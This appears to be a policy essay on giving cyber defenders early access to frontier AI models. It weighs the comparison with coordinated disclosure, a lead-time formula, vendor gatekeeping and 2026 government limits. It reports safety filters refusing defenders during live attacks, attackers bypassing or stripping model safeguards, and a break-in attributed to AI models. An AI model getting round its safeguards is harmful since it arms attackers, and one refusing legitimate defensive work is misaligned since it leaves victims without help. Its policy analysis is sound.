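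### How far the comparison with coordinated disclosure holds

The most developed argument for public rules is an essay by four employees of the US telecoms company Comcast, published by Aspen Digital. It compares early access with coordinated disclosure. They recall that researchers once published flaws without warning, while vendors denied the flaws or treated the researchers as attackers. From the late 1980s, organisations such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University brought the two sides together, and these organisations' practices later became international standards. The authors want a similar system, which they call Responsible Advanced Access, for powerful models.

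In both practices, knowledge that would be dangerous if everyone got it at once goes first to people who can use it to protect others. Both also work better when the rules are public. A researcher who reports a flaw can usually look up how long the vendor has before publication, but a hospital denied access to a model may never learn why.

However, the comparison fails on a basic point because a model's hacking ability has no owner who can fix it. With a software flaw, the finder can normally tell the owner, and secrecy can end once the owner has fixed it. A vendor releasing a model has to choose among thousands of plausible recipients, and there is no clear point at which they have had enough time.

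A flaw report tells a company about a weakness in its own product, while early access to a model lets the company look for weaknesses in everyone's products. Each extra recipient therefore adds a risk of misuse or theft. A disclosure deadline also pushes the company to act, because the researcher will eventually publish. Early access creates no such pressure, so a company can accept the model and do nothing with it.

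Even ordinary disclosure gets complicated when a flaw affects many products. In October 2026, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process based on its two-month response to flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. According to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), the maintainers would first confirm the flaw and build a fix. Organisations such as distributors and hosting companies would then get a head start, followed by governments and then a wider group of operators. Everyone else would get guidance after the patch came out.

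The maintainers would make the final decision about who hears early, based on what an organisation protects, how much time it needs to respond, and whether they can trust it with confidential details. A vendor could sensibly use the same criteria to choose who gets early access to a model. OpenAI also asks how long disclosure windows should be and how to weigh early warnings against the risk of leaks, so the older practice does not already settle those questions.

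A vendor can run an unreleased model on open-source software and report the flaws it finds through ordinary disclosure, without giving anyone early access. An OpenAI researcher quoted by The Vanguard USA said the company now uses a significant amount of its most advanced computing for this work, free of charge. This could meet much of the duty to defenders of open-source software. It doesn't help a bank with private software or a factory with an unusual network, which would have to use the model themselves or hire someone who can.

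### How long the defenders' lead lasts

A simple calculation shows how much early access could achieve. Let E be the months that defenders have a model before its public release. Let G be the months from that release until attackers have a comparable model without effective safeguards. Let R be the months that defenders need, from the day they get the model, to find a flaw, write a fix and install it. Their lead is

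L = E + G − R.

If L is positive, defenders install the fix before attackers get the model. If it is negative, attackers get the model first.

The example sets E to two months, the time between the start of Project Glasswing in April 2026 and the public release of Fable 5 in June. It takes G from AISI's July 2026 estimate. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

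The example sets R at five months, with two months to find and fix the flaw, based on the PHP response, and an assumed three months to install the fix. Three months is optimistic for many organisations, judging by ENISA's survey on patching.

| Situation | Early access (E) | Attackers' delay (G) | Find, patch and deploy (R) | Lead in months (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long delay, automatic updates | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
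| Long delay | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Short delay | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Short delay, no early access | 0 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Short delay, six months to install | 2 | 4 | 8 | −2 |
| Attackers bypass the public model's safeguards at once | 2 | 0 | 5 | −3 |

With a short delay, two months of early access turn defenders' one-month deficit into a one-month lead. Installing the fix two months sooner would do the same, and would also help against flaws found in other ways. The last row shows how much the outcome depends on the public model's protections. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to pass some high-risk requests to an older model, but if attackers can get around such protections on the first day, the head start isn't enough.

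The formula may count early access twice. AISI measures the gap from the closed model's release. If "release" means the day vetted partners first got the model, the 4 to 7 months already include their early access. With the same five-month repair time, the lead would then be between −1 and 2 months.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes other limits of AISI's estimate. The gap varied between tests, AISI used only a few simulated networks, and nobody was actively defending them. The results may also understate what open-weight models can do.

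Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI and the later model GLM-5.3. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites past trends that suggest open-weight models lag by about eight months.

On 23 July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart published a test of the open-weight model Kimi K3, officially reported in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Part of the test was to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into complete exploits. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

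GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If AISI's gap still holds, a comparable open-weight model would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough because it is extrapolated from two older models.

Attackers may not need a comparable model. The security firm Calif found one of the PHP flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Wiz found both independently, and a capable attacker might have done so too. The calculation is also limited to a single flaw that takes five months to repair. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no confirmed fix in September, and for such flaws R could be much longer than any realistic period of early access.

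### Private gatekeepers and those left outside

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview before the company expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. It also points out that selective access lets vendors earn money from their most powerful models while keeping them from criminals. A vendor may therefore have commercial reasons to favour one applicant over another, even if its main aim is defence.

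Comcast employees who have proposed rules for early access argue that private selection by vendors will miss important organisations, because no vendor knows all the software that power grids, banks and communications networks depend on. They also argue that a vendor affects the market when it gives access to one company but refuses its competitor. Comcast has an interest in the proposed rules because it would probably qualify under them, but its rivals probably would too.

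OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told CNN that the company shouldn't be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, reports that OpenAI then opened its programme to vetted agencies at every level of US government. OpenAI's action plan from the same month, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the aim as "democratizing" cyber defence. The programme is now less exclusive, but OpenAI still approves the applicants.

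Small organisations face a different obstacle. Many can't afford to use the most advanced models often, and may have nobody who can check the results. Axios cites a Verizon report in which at least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 targeted a company with fewer than 1,000 employees.

OpenAI responded with *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), which commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support. OpenAI also plans to reach hospitals, schools and water utilities through the companies that manage their security. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* warns that this shifts more of the oversight to those companies. Attackers already abuse the remote-management tools that such companies use, so a breach at one of them could expose many customers.

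A small organisation can also benefit from early access given to others. If Mozilla repairs Firefox before attackers find the flaws, a hospital only has to install the update. This is a good reason to give software makers access before most software users. But the hospital would still need its own tools or outside help to find a badly configured server.

Access also differs between countries. Ee and Kraprayoon say that the first Glasswing partners were mostly large US firms, although many systems the whole internet depends on are elsewhere. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, ENISA, Ukraine's digital ministry, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the company's users. Governments without such ties to the US would have to rely on others to share fixes. Even an ally can't plan with confidence if the vendor or the vendor's government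 can withdraw access.

### Defenders refused while attackers are not

Some of the strongest complaints come from defenders who needed help with an attack already under way. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's models, its team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI services, but the services' safety controls blocked requests containing the necessary attack commands and exploit code. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, reports that the team instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The model helped reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days.

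In October, the company behind the OpenCode coding agent said it had been under attack for 48 hours. Frontier models helped at first, then refused because of their filters. Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an opinion piece by two Yale law students, says OpenCode had already applied to OpenAI's programme and happened to be accepted during the attack.

Daybreak Blue has drawn similar complaints. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA, security researchers object to its limits because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

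The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues more broadly that vendors should make cyber-capable closed models widely available and watch for abuse. He thinks serious attackers will mostly avoid closed models because the vendor can see what they do and block them. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. Baloo compares restricting access to the 1990s export controls on encryption, which in her view mainly delayed defenders.

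In support of his view, Saxe noted on 1 July that attackers haven't completely changed their methods, although AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for years. The Yale students cite a later Microsoft announcement that a Chinese state-linked group had used AI to attack hundreds of organisations and tried to breach more than 2,250 Microsoft systems. This weakens any argument that attackers are slow to adopt AI, but it doesn't prove that closed models made the difference.

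His proposal also depends on vendors catching abuse before it does harm. A model can build an exploit in hours, and the user still has the exploit after the vendor blocks the account. Wide release with monitoring is therefore safer for tasks such as reviewing code than for writing attacks on live systems, though the two can be hard to tell apart.

The Hugging Face and OpenCode cases are weak evidence for a duty to give access before release. Both teams needed a model that would answer during an attack, and a model already on sale would have been enough if it hadn't refused. Even six months of early access for partners might not help a company in that position. The Yale students propose a more direct remedy, a government emergency service that would give victims monitored access without the usual restrictions for perhaps 72 hours. CISA could verify many victims quickly because nearly 7,800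 critical-infrastructure organisations already use its free scanning service.

### What the proposals would require

The proposals differ mainly in how much they include beyond access. BSA, which asks for the least, wants governments and industry to agree on one voluntary process with defined criteria and roles, understandable decisions, and coordination between countries. Defenders would get first use of a model that passed the process's threshold, with priority for critical infrastructure. However, a vendor in a hurry could refuse to take part, and the process would then fail when defenders most needed it.

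The Comcast authors want public answers to five questions:

- who is eligible;
- what participants must do in return;
- in what order they get access;
- who coordinates the process;
- who sets and enforces the rules.

Supporters of the proposal think existing bodies could organise early access without heavy regulation or licences. Vendors would lose some freedom to choose partners, and participants would have to handle the model securely and share what they learned. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would answer much of the complaint about secrecy. The proposal deals less well with vendors that ignore the criteria, which wouldn't be binding unless a law or contract made them so.

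Ee and Kraprayoon ask for much more than early access. In 2025 they coined the term "differential access" for a strategy of shaping access to AI so that it favours defence over attack. The strategy includes keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers and giving defenders tools they can use and people to operate them. They compare a restricted release to a pandemic lockdown, which buys time but achieves little unless someone uses it to make and distribute vaccines.

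They propose a government-backed programme that would first decide which defenders matter most, such as energy and water companies, and makers of software that many others rely on. It would then turn models into tools those defenders can deploy, and send engineers to help. They cite a US programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch security flaws in hospitals. They admit that restricted release delays a model's benefits, makes vendors' claims harder to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

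Their approach fits the calculation better than early access alone, because tools and staff shorten R for every flaw. But governments would have to provide most of what they ask for, and it would cost far more than holding a model back for a few weeks. If they are right, a vendor's duty to give early access would meet only a small part of defenders' needs.

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies signed *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that OpenAI published. It asks AI companies for "responsible model access", significant funding, training and hands-on support, especially for critical infrastructure with few resources. It also asks governments to expand trusted access programmes faster. The letter doesn't say that defenders should get access before a public release, so a vendor could honour it by subsidising models already on sale. The signatures show wide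 support for helping defenders, but not for a mandatory waiting period.

OpenAI went further in a policy blueprint on 21 October, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It says governments should require model developers, hosting services, companies that deploy AI, and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI also wants defenders to have the means to find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available, which is close to the argument for a duty to give them early access. The blueprint describes the present as a limited "defender's window".

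OpenAI sells models to the defenders it wants to equip, so the blueprint also serves its business. Still, a legal minimum for all vendors could help the more careful ones, which otherwise risk losing customers when they delay a release.

### The US government's limits in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government made some of these decisions for vendors. It shut down access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, then later let the company start releasing it again to a limited group of government-approved organisations. It also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview for the time being, because of national security concerns. Axios reported that Anthropic was still negotiating over Fable 5. Ji and Lohn describe the measures against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as export controls, which the government later revoked.

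The order and the request show that a government can limit access to a model for a period even when the vendor wants to release it. That partly answers the complaint about private gatekeepers, since a government is more accountable to the public than a company is. But defenders don't necessarily benefit. Shutting down Mythos 5 also denied it to defenders until the government approved some of them. Axios said the changing barriers made it almost impossible for small and medium-sized companies to use the most advanced US models consistently.

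Also in June, a presidential memorandum promised the government's national security staff the best available models "without delay". As Ondrejka describes it, this instruction covers the government's own staff and doesn't give hospitals, software maintainers or security companies a general right to get a model before the public.

In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules. These would include testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting, and evaluations that a model would have to pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The evaluations could delay a model's release, but if only the testers can use the model in the meantime, other defenders gain no time to search their own software for flaws.

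None of these measures establishes a legal duty to give defenders early access. According to the Comcast paper, developers alone decide who gets it, and BSA is still asking for a voluntary process, which suggests that the US had no general requirement at the time. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws and secure their own products, which is different from sharing a model. Another country's law or a government contract may oblige a particular vendor to provide access.
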